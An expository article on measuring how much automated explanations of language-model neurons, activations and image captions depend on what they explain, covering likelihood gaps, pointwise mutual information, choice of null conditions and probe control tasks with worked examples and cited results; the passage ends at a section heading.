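# Measuring how much an automated explanation depends on the thing it explains

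## What it means for an explanation to depend on its object

Language models now write many of the descriptions that researchers use to understand other language models. A researcher may want to know what a single neuron responds to, what a vector of numbers halfway through a computation represents, or why a model rejected a loan application. A second model can read the relevant material and write a paragraph of explanation. These automated explanations take little effort to produce and are easy to read, but they are hard to check, because a language model can write a sensible paragraph about almost anything, including things it has no access to. Researchers have therefore built measures of how much an explanation depends on the thing it describes.

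*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an example about a person called Alice. One model, the target, reads a sentence about Alice. At each layer and each token (a word or piece of a word), the target computes an activation, a long vector of numbers. A researcher copies an activation from the target into a verbalizer, a language model that describes activations in words, and asks which country Alice comes from. Suppose the verbalizer answers "France".

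Suppose a verbalizer is given a target model's activation from a sentence about Alice, is asked which country she is from, and answers "France". That answer could have come from three places. The target may have learned during training that this Alice is French, and its activation may encode that fact even though the sentence doesn't mention it. The sentence may have been "Alice took the train home to Lyon", in which case anyone could have answered from the text alone. Or the sentence may have given no clue, and the verbalizer guessed a country where many women are named Alice. The answer is the same in all three cases, but the researcher learns something about the target only if the target's own knowledge produced it.

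An explanation can also draw on both its object and the explainer's own knowledge. In the scenario that worries Li and colleagues, the verbalizer gets the words of the input sentence from the activation, then works out the country from its own knowledge. A different activation would have led to a different answer, but the researcher could have got the original answer by giving the sentence to any competent model.

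The *object* is the thing being explained, which is an activation here and a neuron or a decision elsewhere. The *explainer* is the model that writes the explanation, and its *prior* is what it would write from its own knowledge without access to the object. *Side information* is material that anyone can read without access to the object, such as the sentence about Alice. A *reader* is a person or model that uses the explanation to predict something. *Grounding* is how much the content of an explanation depends on the object, beyond what the prior and the side information would have supplied.

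A related term is privileged information, which Li and colleagues use for information that one can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by black-box means such as prompting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a looser condition for what they call privileged access, requiring a report to depend on features of the hidden states that nobody could recover from the input alone. If the target has learned that Alice is French, a report of that fact meets the looser condition. On a strict reading of the narrower definition, the fact is not privileged, because one can get it by asking the target. Yet Li and colleagues test verbalizers on facts of this kind, which they train into the target through invented biographies, so the looser condition fits their practice better.

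Even the looser condition needs a qualification. Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the weights and the text together completely determine the activation. An observer with the weights and unlimited computation would learn nothing from the activation that they couldn't work out from the text. "Not recoverable from the input" therefore has to mean not recoverable by someone who lacks the weights.

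### The explainers and what they receive

Some explainers describe single neurons. A neuron produces one number at each token. The explainer receives text excerpts with markers around the tokens that activate the neuron and returns a short description of what those places have in common, such as "names of family members". *NeuronScope* (2026), a framework for explaining neurons that respond to several unrelated things, adds a warning to the prompt that the description can rely only on words before the activating one, since the neuron has no access to later text.

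The same procedure works for sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Training doesn't name these directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how a person or a model names each one afterwards by looking at the inputs where it is most active and finding what they share. In both cases the explainer has no access to the network. The only information it receives about the object is where the marks fall, and the excerpts around them are side information.

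Verbalizers take activations directly. The activation oracle, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) present in *Activation Oracles*, receives one or more activations and a question in English, and returns an answer. In one test, the target model reads only "My name is" followed by an invented person's name, and the oracle is asked for that person's favourite food, which the text doesn't mention. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly without expressing doubt, because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

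A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, takes a single activation as input, without a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) pair a verbalizer, which writes a few short paragraphs on whatever it finds in the activation, with a second model that turns the text back into a vector. After Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the NLA's text for the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written its rhyme.

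Free-text rationales explain a decision in prose. The explainer receives the case that the model decided, usually with the decision itself. The explainer may be the deciding model or a separate generator. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) note in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that developers have trained such generators on example explanations, which doesn't guarantee that the rationales reflect the model's actual reasoning. Explainers of this kind have the most side information. Because they see the whole case, they can construct a good argument for the decision without using any information about how the model reached it.

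### Grounding, truth, plausibility and faithfulness

A grounded claim can be false. A verbalizer that confuses two neighbouring countries might answer "Belgium" whenever the activation encodes France and "France" whenever it encodes Belgium. Its answers would follow the activation perfectly and be wrong every time. Real errors are less clear-cut. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on a passage about Korean historical records, and it referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a specific source that the passage never mentions. The Korean theme presumably came from the activation, but the title seems to come from the explainer's prior about what usually accompanies such a theme. A fluent, specific claim that the object does not support is usually called a *confabulation*.

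An ungrounded claim can also be true. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The description is accurate, but the model may produce it only because its training data taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture. Lindsey therefore also requires that the description change accordingly if the internal state were different. A further condition excludes descriptions that the model could infer by rereading its own earlier output, which would be a form of side information.

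A single sentence can be partly grounded. In some experiments, researchers inject a vector for a known concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open-source models can detect an anomaly even when they cannot reliably name the concept, and that they then tend to name common, concrete concepts. The report of an anomaly depends on the object, but much of the naming comes from the model's prior, so it makes sense to assess grounding claim by claim.

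Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge would see good reason to act on it. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

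Šekrst and Geld apply findings from a psychology experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues to NLAs. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and on some trials the experimenters secretly handed them the other one. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had never made, in wording that differed little from the reasons people gave for their real choices. The experimenters could show that the reasons did not match the original choice because they had a record of it, but no such record exists for most claims about what a language model believes or intends.

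An explanation can also give a correct argument without being faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), on explanations for tasks that combine images and text, distinguishes faithfulness from giving the right argument for the task, which does not depend on how a particular model decided. If a model recognises horses in photographs by a copyright tag in the corner, an explanation that cites manes and hooves is correct but unfaithful.

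Faithfulness requires more than grounding. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and forms an internal state for Texas before answering "Austin". A verbalizer that reads this internal state and answers "the Lone Star State" has correctly identified Texas from it, but its reader still does not know what the internal state contributes to the model's answer. Because nobody can observe the decision process directly, researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it as an open validation problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models. Grounding, however, can be tested by swapping the object and seeing whether the text changes.

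### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Many of the measures are in bits. Learning that an event with probability p happened yields −log₂ p bits of information, so rarer events yield more. A fair coin landing heads yields 1 bit, and two heads in a row, which has probability 1/4, yields 2.

A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole explanation is the product of these probabilities, so its *log-probability* is the sum of their logarithms. Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a joint probability of 1/64 and a base-2 log-probability of −6, so the text takes 6 bits to encode. Many papers use natural logarithms and count in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

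*Entropy* is the average number of bits that an outcome yields, and so a measure of uncertainty beforehand:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The entropy of a fair coin flip is 1 bit, but it falls to 0.47 bits if the coin lands heads nine times in ten, because the result is easier to predict.

Now someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a friend who saw it reports the result, correctly nine times in ten. Uncertainty about the coin was 1 bit before the report and is 0.47 bits after it. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the *mutual information* between coin and report:

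I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The same number is the average of log₂ [p(x|y) / p(x)], where p(x|y) is the probability of the actual outcome given the report and p(x) is its probability without the report. A correct report raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.85 bits, while a mistaken one lowers it to 0.1, a loss of 2.32 bits. Weighting each by how often it happens again gives an average of 0.53 bits.

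Two other friends show that mutual information does not measure accuracy. One always reports the opposite of what happened. Every report is false, but the mutual information is a full bit because a listener who knows this can reverse each report. The other says "heads" whatever happens, which is right half the time but carries zero bits. The first friend is like the verbalizer that mixes up France and Belgium, and the second is like the model that recites what it is.

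Side information enters through conditioning. If the listener already has a video of the toss, Z, the friend's report adds nothing:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z) = 0

If E is an explanation, O its object and S the side information, then the conditional mutual information I(E;O|S) is a natural candidate for measuring how grounded the explanation is. Taken literally, it has a problem that Denamganaï raised. When the model is fixed and S is the full input text, the text determines the activation, so I(E;O|S) is zero no matter how good the verbalizer is. It can be positive when the model may vary or when S leaves out part of the input.

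Processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Denamganaï applies this rule, the *data-processing inequality*, to facts Y that the transcript T settles by itself. With h for the activation and Z now for the explanation, I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;h) ≤ I(Y;T), so an explanation can contain at most as much information about such facts as the transcript does. An explanation may still make a fact easier to find, because the inequality does not limit how easily a reader with limited computation can use the information.

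### Two questions a measure can ask

An explanation depends on its object if it changes when the object changes. The cleanest test holds the text fixed and varies the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses copies of four base models, each copy fine-tuned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever writing it. Although the verbalizers had trained only on the original models, their explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Hints in the text could account for some of that. To rule them out, an experimenter would run the same text through several copies and check whether the explanations name different words.

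The other question is whether a reader learns something true about the object. Denamganaï distinguishes *provenance*, meaning that an account comes from the conversation behind the activation, from *truth*. A correct account with one detail altered still has the right provenance but is false, and an account of some other conversation may happen to be true of this one. A test that asks readers to match explanations to conversations measures provenance, even if it looks like a test of accuracy. Provenance and truth can also diverge within a single training run. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard NLA training made explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also increased the unsupported detail in them.

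"Learns something true" is ambiguous, as a hypothetical system from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. The system explains each decision with a heat map that highlights the input words that supposedly mattered. The map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the maps of content words more convincing, so they trust the model when it is right and do better at their task. They learn something true, that the model is probably right this time, even though the map's claims about which words mattered are random. A measure that scores only the reader's success would rate this system highly, so it matters whether the reader has to rely on what the explanation claims.

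## Likelihood gaps: how much the object changes what the explainer says

When a verbalizer receives Alice's activation and answers "France", it assigns that word some probability. It would also have assigned the word some probability without the activation. If the two probabilities are equal, the activation made no difference to the answer. The *likelihood gap* expresses this comparison in bits. For an explanation e and an object a,

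gap(e, a) = log₂ p(e|a) − log₂ p(e)

Here p(e|a) is the probability that the explainer writes e when given a, and p(e) is the probability that it writes e for an object drawn at random, which is the average of p(e|a) over all objects. If the verbalizer answers "France" half the time when given this activation and one time in sixteen across all activations, the gap is −1 − (−4) = 3 bits. A negative gap means the object made the explanation less likely than usual.

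The quantity is older than language models. Its usual name is *pointwise mutual information*, and Williams (2023), in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, describes how linguists use it to find words that occur together more often than chance predicts, and how drug regulators use it to spot side effects that turn up unusually often with one drug. It is the same in both directions:

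log₂ [p(e|a) / p(e)] = log₂ [p(e,a) / (p(e) p(a))] = log₂ [p(a|e) / p(a)]

So a reader who knows the explainer's habits and sees an explanation with a gap of 3 bits should think this object eight times as likely as before. *On the Symmetry of Evidential Support* (Molnar, 2026) collects seven proofs of the underlying rule that if B makes A more likely, then A makes B more likely. The gap averaged over all objects and their explanations is the mutual information I(E;A), as it was for the coin toss and the friend's report.

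To compute a gap, an experimenter takes a finished explanation and has a model score it twice, once with the object and once under a null condition in which the object is missing or replaced. The model writes nothing new. It only assigns a probability to each token of the existing text, and the experimenter adds up the differences:

gap = Σₜ [log₂ p(eₜ | a, e₍<t₎) − log₂ p(eₜ | null, e₍<t₎)]

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so the words that first reveal something gain the most bits. For example, the NLA that read a passage on Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. If its text had introduced the Korean records before naming the title, the word "Korean" would probably have gained many bits and the title few, because the title is fairly likely after a mention of Korean records, even without the activation. A string of tokens with gaps near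 zero can therefore mark where the explainer began to rely mainly on its prior.

### An example with 32 units

An experimenter picks one of a network's 32 units uniformly at random, and an explainer describes it. If the explainer always gives each unit its own description, then p(e|a) = 1 and p(e) = 1/32, so the gap is 0 − (−5) = 5 bits. No explainer can average more than that in this setup, because the choice of unit contains only 5 bits of information.

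| What the explainer writes | p(e given a) | p(e) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different, correct description for each unit | 1 | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| One of four correct topic labels, each shared by eight units | 1 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| "This unit responds to text", every time | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| The 32 descriptions, each moved to a wrong unit | 1 | 1/32 | 5 bits |

In the last row, the explainer describes the unit for French cities as a unit for legal terms, the unit for legal terms as a unit for negative numbers, and so on through all 32. Every description is false, like the reports of the friend who always gave the opposite of the coin toss. But each description is still used for exactly one unit, so neither probability changes and the gap stays at 5 bits, well above the 2 bits for the accurate topic labels.

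Guessing lowers the average gap. Suppose the explainer uses the unit only half the time and otherwise picks one of the 32 descriptions at random. It writes the unit's own description with probability 33/64, which gives a gap of 4.04 bits. Otherwise it writes another unit's description, which gives a gap of −1 bit. The average is 1.6 bits, less than half of the 5 bits it would get by always using the unit, because a reader can't tell which descriptions were guesses.

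### Choosing the null condition

With 32 units, anyone can work out p(e) exactly. Nobody can average over every activation that a language model might produce, so in practice the experimenter substitutes some other distribution, q(e). The cost of getting it wrong has an exact form:

average of log₂ [p(e|a) / q(e)]
= average of log₂ [p(e|a) / p(e)] + average of log₂ [p(e) / q(e)]
= I(E;A) + KL(p(e) ‖ q(e))

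The last term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average number of bits per explanation wasted by encoding explanations with q's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is zero when q matches p and positive otherwise. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) uses this identity to bound mutual information from above. A wrong null condition therefore always inflates the average gap. For example, the explainer that always writes "This unit responds to text" ignores the unit, but each of its explanations scores 3 bits if the null condition gives that sentence a probability of 1/8.

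Among several candidate null conditions, the one with the lowest average gap therefore comes closest to the true value. This holds only if p(e|a) comes from the explainer that wrote the text. If a separate model scores the text, its errors in p(e|a) lower the average while errors in the null raise it, so the result may be above or below the true value.

The simplest null is a blank in place of the object. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) score an image caption with and without the image. They note that the pass without the image gives a model's prior, not the exact frequency of captions in the data. A blank may also be unlike anything the model saw in training, in which case the model's probabilities could be odd for reasons unrelated to the object.

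A mean activation at least has the right format for a verbalizer. But the verbalizer processes it as a single activation, and the text it writes need not resemble the mix of texts it writes for the originals. Suppose that, given the average activation of the 32 units, the explainer nearly always writes "general text" and writes each real description with probability 1/1024. Each description then scores 10 bits, twice the 5 bits that the choice of unit can convey.

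Swapping in a different real object avoids strange inputs, but the gap from a single swap depends heavily on which object is chosen. With the four topic labels, the gap is zero if the new unit has the same topic and infinite if it has a different one, because the explainer never gives that unit the original label. Averaging the gaps over many swaps doesn't help, because each swapped object is a wrong null condition and adds its own KL term.

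The better order is to average the probabilities over many objects and only then take the logarithm:

q(e) = (1/N) Σⱼ p(e|aⱼ)

If the N objects include the true one, this sum contains the term p(e|a)/N, so q(e) is at least p(e|a)/N, the ratio p(e|a)/q(e) is at most N, and the gap is at most log₂ N. With eight of the 32 units in the average, the unique descriptions score 3 bits instead of 5. An experimenter would need more than a million objects to certify a gap of 20 bits. Leaving the true object out of the average removes the cap but can overestimate the gap. Poole and colleagues show that for independently drawn objects, including the true object gives a lower bound on the mutual information and excluding it gives an upper bound. Reporting both gives a range that contains the answer, but the range can be too wide to be useful. For the unique descriptions, it runs from 3 bits to infinity.

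### Holding the side information fixed

A large gap can still come from side information, such as the sentence about Alice's train home to Lyon. The remedy is to supply that information, s, in both passes:

gap(e, a | s) = log₂ p(e|a,s) − log₂ p(e|s)

Suppose the text excerpts for each of the 32 units make its topic obvious. Given the excerpts, the topic label is certain with or without the unit, so the label's gap falls from 2 bits to 0. The gap for a unique description falls from 5 bits to 3, because the excerpts already narrow the choice from 32 units to eight.

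Li and colleagues found that on some of the tasks earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers, descriptions of activations did not seem to add anything to what the verbalizer could get from the target's input text. A plain likelihood gap on such a task could be large and still give no information about the target beyond its input.

Despite Denamganaï's objection, this conditional gap can be positive even when s is the full input text, because an ordinary scoring model has neither the target's weights nor unlimited computation. A positive gap measures what the activation adds for that particular scorer, which is a form of what later work calls usable information.

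A well-chosen swap can serve the same purpose without an explicit s. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), on a small vision-language model for cybersecurity, describes a test in which the model must read nine kinds of text field from images such as a security dashboard or a log table. The null condition is a different image with the same template and the same type of question, so recognising the template gives no advantage on the real image over the swapped one. The test compares accuracies instead of likelihoods. A field passes if accuracy is at least 60% on the real image and at least 40 percentage points higher than on the swapped one. Only two of the nine fields passed, and the same two passed after several changes to the training data and the learning rate.

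### Picking neuron descriptions with the gap

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) used the gap to choose explanations. Its system, MILAN, describes neurons in vision models. It represents each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with a mask marking the active regions, and looks for a description that those regions make much more likely than it would be for any other neuron.

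Both probabilities had to come from trained models. For each of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision networks, the researchers had three people describe what the neuron's highlighted regions had in common. They trained a captioning network on these descriptions to estimate p(e|a), and a language model on the text alone to estimate p(e). Given the KL term, the language model is a sensible null because it learned from the same kind of sentence that MILAN writes.

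Maximising the plain gap produced clumsy text. Words like "the" are common in descriptions of every neuron, so subtracting log p(e) penalises them. Hernandez and colleagues therefore gave the null term a weight of 0.2:

score(e) = log p(e|a) − 0.2 log p(e)

Rearranged, this is 0.2 times the gap plus 0.8 times log p(e|a), so most of the weight is on ordinary likelihood. MILAN also uses the score only to rank 50 candidates that are already likely given the images.

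The researchers trained the system on all the networks except one, then compared its descriptions of the remaining network with the human ones using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Across four networks, choosing by likelihood alone scored 0.34, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.30, while choosing by the weighted gap scored 0.38, 0.37, 0.35 and 0.31. The improvement is consistent but modest, and the comparison is imprecise because the human annotators agreed with one another at only 0.17 to 0.27 on the same networks.

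An editing experiment gives better evidence that the descriptions track something real. Hernandez and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct label printed in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random labels printed there. They used MILAN's descriptions to identify 300 units that responded to text. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points from a baseline of 58.8%, whereas deleting units without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point.

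MILAN also made mistakes that a gap would not catch. It described one neuron as a detector of "noodle dishes", though people had labelled that neuron as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects. It also labelled a neuron for crowds "athletes". The images may well have made those descriptions more likely than usual. MILAN receives only 15 images per neuron, so its gap measures dependence on those images. Two neurons that share their top images but differ elsewhere would therefore get the same description.

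### Correcting for language priors in image captions

The gap is easier to study with captioned images, because the correct caption is known. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, used models that generate text from an image to pick the correct caption from several candidates, by comparing how likely the model was to generate each one. This method was 99.5% accurate on ARO-Flickr, a benchmark where the wrong captions are the correct caption with its words shuffled and chance is 20%. When they replaced the image with random noise, accuracy was still 99.1%. The image made little difference because "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water" is an unlikely sentence whatever the image contains.

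More recent work treats such blind scores as a standard control. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) recommends reporting a blind score next to any score that uses text, and concludes that improvements on ARO's word-order tests are not evidence of grounding. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) derives a separate measure from the null pass by comparing the probability a text-only model gives its own guess with the probability it gives the correct completion.

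Lin and colleagues corrected for the prior by dividing it out to an adjustable degree:

p(caption | image) / p(caption)^α

With α = 0 this is the raw likelihood, and with α = 1 its logarithm is the likelihood gap. The best α depends on the incorrect captions in the test. If captions are as common or rare in the test as in the training data, the prior helps identify the correct one and should stay in the score. If all the candidates are equally plausible, the prior only biases the model towards common sentences.

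On ARO-Flickr, full correction cut accuracy from 99.5% to 44.5%. That makes it a poor way to choose captions, but a measure of grounding should do roughly this, because the correction removes the knowledge of English that was producing the answers. On Winoground, the model scores a point only if it matches each of two images with its own caption, so always preferring the more common caption scores nothing. Full correction raised the score there from 27.5 to 33.7, and on EqBen, a similar benchmark, from 9.6 to 19.8. Results on SugarCrepe, whose wrong captions come from a language model and read naturally, fell in between. On the part where the wrong caption replaces a word or phrase, accuracy was 93.3% without correction, 83.2% with full correction, and 95.1% with α tuned to the benchmark. Even on this part, the model got 75.9% right from noise images, where chance is 50%.

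Correction also helped on the model's own training data, where in theory the raw likelihood should have been the best choice. With 100 captions to choose from, accuracy rose from 59% to 94%. Lin and colleagues infer that the model assigns too much probability to common sentences even when it has the image. They model this bias as an extra factor, p(caption)^β, in both passes, so dividing one likelihood by the other cancels it. This is a good reason to use the same model for both passes.

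The choice of null mattered a great deal in these experiments. On Winoground, three noise images worked slightly better than a thousand real images from the training set. On two large retrieval benchmarks, the noise images did badly:

| Null condition, with α = 1 | COCO, correct caption ranked first | Flickr30k, correct caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19.7% | 34.6% |
| Three noise images | 24.4% | 27.8% |
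| Average over the test images | 46.2% | 58.7% |

On Flickr30k, correcting with noise images was worse than not correcting, but averaging over real images from the test improved accuracy by 24 points.

### Caption detail and invented detail

In a test that did not involve choosing captions, Chen and colleagues examined whether captions with more information about their images make better training data for an image generator. They wrote captions for the same images in 15 styles and trained a separate generator on each style. To measure the gap, they scored the captions with and without the image and added up the differences over content words. Caption styles with larger gaps produced lower final training loss, and the relationship was almost linear (a correlation of −0.984). A line fitted to nine of the styles also predicted the loss for the other six. Retelling the same facts in longer prose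 raised the gap slightly and left the loss almost unchanged, whereas adding new fields, such as the positions of objects, raised the gap and lowered the loss.

This is the strongest evidence here that the gap tracks something useful beyond itself, though Chen and colleagues trained each generator only once. All 15 styles drew on the same annotations of the same images. No style was systematically false, so the experiment could not have distinguished informative captions from merely distinctive ones, like the 32 misplaced descriptions.

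The likelihood gap also doesn't penalise invention. *MaxIM* (2026), a paper on training models to write summaries, makes this point about summaries that only have to help predict a later outcome. If the prediction needs few bits, a short passage can supply them, and the writer can fill the remaining space with a made-up narrative that leaves the prediction unchanged. Similarly, a made-up sentence that is equally likely with and without the object adds zero bits to the likelihood gap, so an explanation with one grounded sentence and nine invented ones can score the same as the grounded sentence alone. Dividing the total by the number of tokens would lower that score, but it would also penalise honest explanations written in full sentences.

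### Rare words and long texts

Since no probability exceeds 1, the gap cannot exceed −log₂ p(e), so only an unusual explanation can score highly. This is partly desirable, because a description that fits every neuron is of little use. But Williams shows that the score also rises with rarity when the strength of the association stays the same. He fixes the odds ratio, a measure of association that does not depend on how common the events are, and lowers the probability of both events from 0.5 to 0.001. Pointwise mutual information rises from 0.68 to 3.96 bits. The probabilities of rare events are also the hardest to estimate.

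One remedy is to divide the score by −log₂ p(e,a), which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. In the example with 32 units, the unique descriptions and the misplaced descriptions then both score 1, and the topic labels score 0.4.

Wording matters most when the null condition comes from a different model. An explainer that always writes "lagomorph" where others write "rabbit" conveys the same information, and would get the same gap if the null were its own true p(e). But a general-purpose language model used as the null assigns "lagomorph" a much lower probability, which inflates the gap. This error grows with length. If the null underestimates the log-probability of the explainer's text by an average of 0.1 bits per token because of its style, a 300-token explanation gains 30 bits unrelated to its object. Comparing two explainers by their total gaps is therefore risky unless their texts are similar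 in length and style.

### Working without token probabilities

All of this requires a model's probability for each token, which many commercial models do not provide. Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, tried asking for the probabilities in a prompt. They tested this on data where human answers supply the true values. In one dataset, people see a word and write the first word that comes to mind. After "shove", 94% wrote "push", which makes up 0.05% of all responses, so the gap is about 10.9 bits.

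Woodrow and Piech show the model a few candidate answers and an "other" option, so that it doesn't have to assign all its probability to the listed answers. They separately ask it how common each answer is overall. On word association, the resulting gaps had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true gaps. The correlation rose to 0.88 when they replaced the model's estimates of overall frequency with the real frequencies, so much of the error was in p(e), the null term, rather than in the model's judgement of how one word leads to another.

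They also applied the method to summaries of what 100 programming students understood. For each student, they compared an expert teacher's summary with a generic one and tested which better distinguished the student's code from other students' code. With the prompted method, the expert's summary scored higher in 88% of comparisons, and in 73.5% when the code came from later work that the teacher had not seen. The baseline was GEM, an existing method that measures how much a summary raises the probability of the code, directly from token probabilities. With GEM and a small Llama model, the expert's summary scored higher in only 27% and 18% of comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance. In exact arithmetic, a summary that fits any student should have a gap close to zero, so a gap computed from real token probabilities can still rank explanations in the wrong order.

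## Control tasks, randomised objects and altered objects

Measuring a likelihood gap requires good token probabilities, which are not always available. Researchers can also test for dependence by changing the object, or breaking its connection to the explanation, then repeating the procedure and comparing the results. An early version of this approach comes from work on *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations.

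A probe might read a language model's activation at each word and predict the word's part of speech with 97% accuracy. The model may have worked out from context whether "run" is a noun or a verb. But the activation also reveals which word it belongs to, so the probe may have memorised that "dog" is a noun. The probe would then resemble the verbalizer that gets the words of a sentence from an activation and supplies Alice's country from its own knowledge.

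### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, estimated how much a probe can memorise by training it on a second task that it can learn only by memorising. They call this a *control task*. For parts of speech, it works as follows:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in proportion to how common the tags are.
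2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb throughout.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on real tags. The difference is the *selectivity*.

The random tags follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to learn each word's tag separately. It can only guess the tags of words missing from its training data.

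Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They compared a linear probe, which computes weighted sums of the numbers in an activation, with multilayer probes, which pass the activation through a small neural network.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
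| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

With 1,000 hidden units, the multilayer probe gained only 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task, but it could memorise almost any set of tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. For the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help. Using far fewer hidden units helped, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

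Ranking objects by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what the model has computed from context.

Verbalizers have far more capacity to memorise than any of these probes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar comparison to choose how much to scale up an activation before inserting it into their NLA verbalizer. At each scale, they trained one verbalizer on the correct text summaries and another on randomised ones, then chose the scale with the largest difference in final loss. A verbalizer trained on randomised summaries can still learn their style and usual content, so the difference estimates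 what the activation contributes. They used this comparison only as a rough tuning tool, partly because a larger scale also changes the loss at the start of training.

### Control accuracy depends on the object too

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the probe could learn them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested that assumption by running the same control task on two versions of GPT-2, one trained and one with random weights. Besides ordinary probes, they used a prompting method that keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and trains only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, so that GPT-2, given a sentence and the word to label, predicts the label as its next token.

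| Method | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Trained GPT-2: random tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: real tags | Random GPT-2: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it learns the most on its own. The results on the random network suggest the opposite, because prompting did barely better there than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), while the multilayer probe reached 47.9%.

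Accuracy on random tags depends on the network as well as the probe. Between the trained network and the random one, it fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for the multilayer probe and from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting. To memorise a tag for each word, a probe must first recognise the word, and the trained network seems to make that easier. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is good at memorising or that the object makes the input easy to read. The random network is not a neutral comparison either. Li, Cotterell and Sachan suggest that its noise may prevent the prefix from learning at all.

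*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a more basic objection. It argues that there is no good reason to penalise memorisation, and that researchers need more complex probes to avoid misjudging what a model has learned. The objection is strong if the aim is to find everything an activation contains. It matters less for grounding, where the experimenter wants to exclude whatever anyone could get by looking up the word.

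The choice of control may matter less in practice than this dispute suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that, for part-of-speech tagging in English, French and Spanish, selectivity agreed closely with a rival criterion that degrades the representation instead of the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) keeps the control tasks but replaces accuracy with description length, so there is no need to search for a selective probe.

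### Randomising the object

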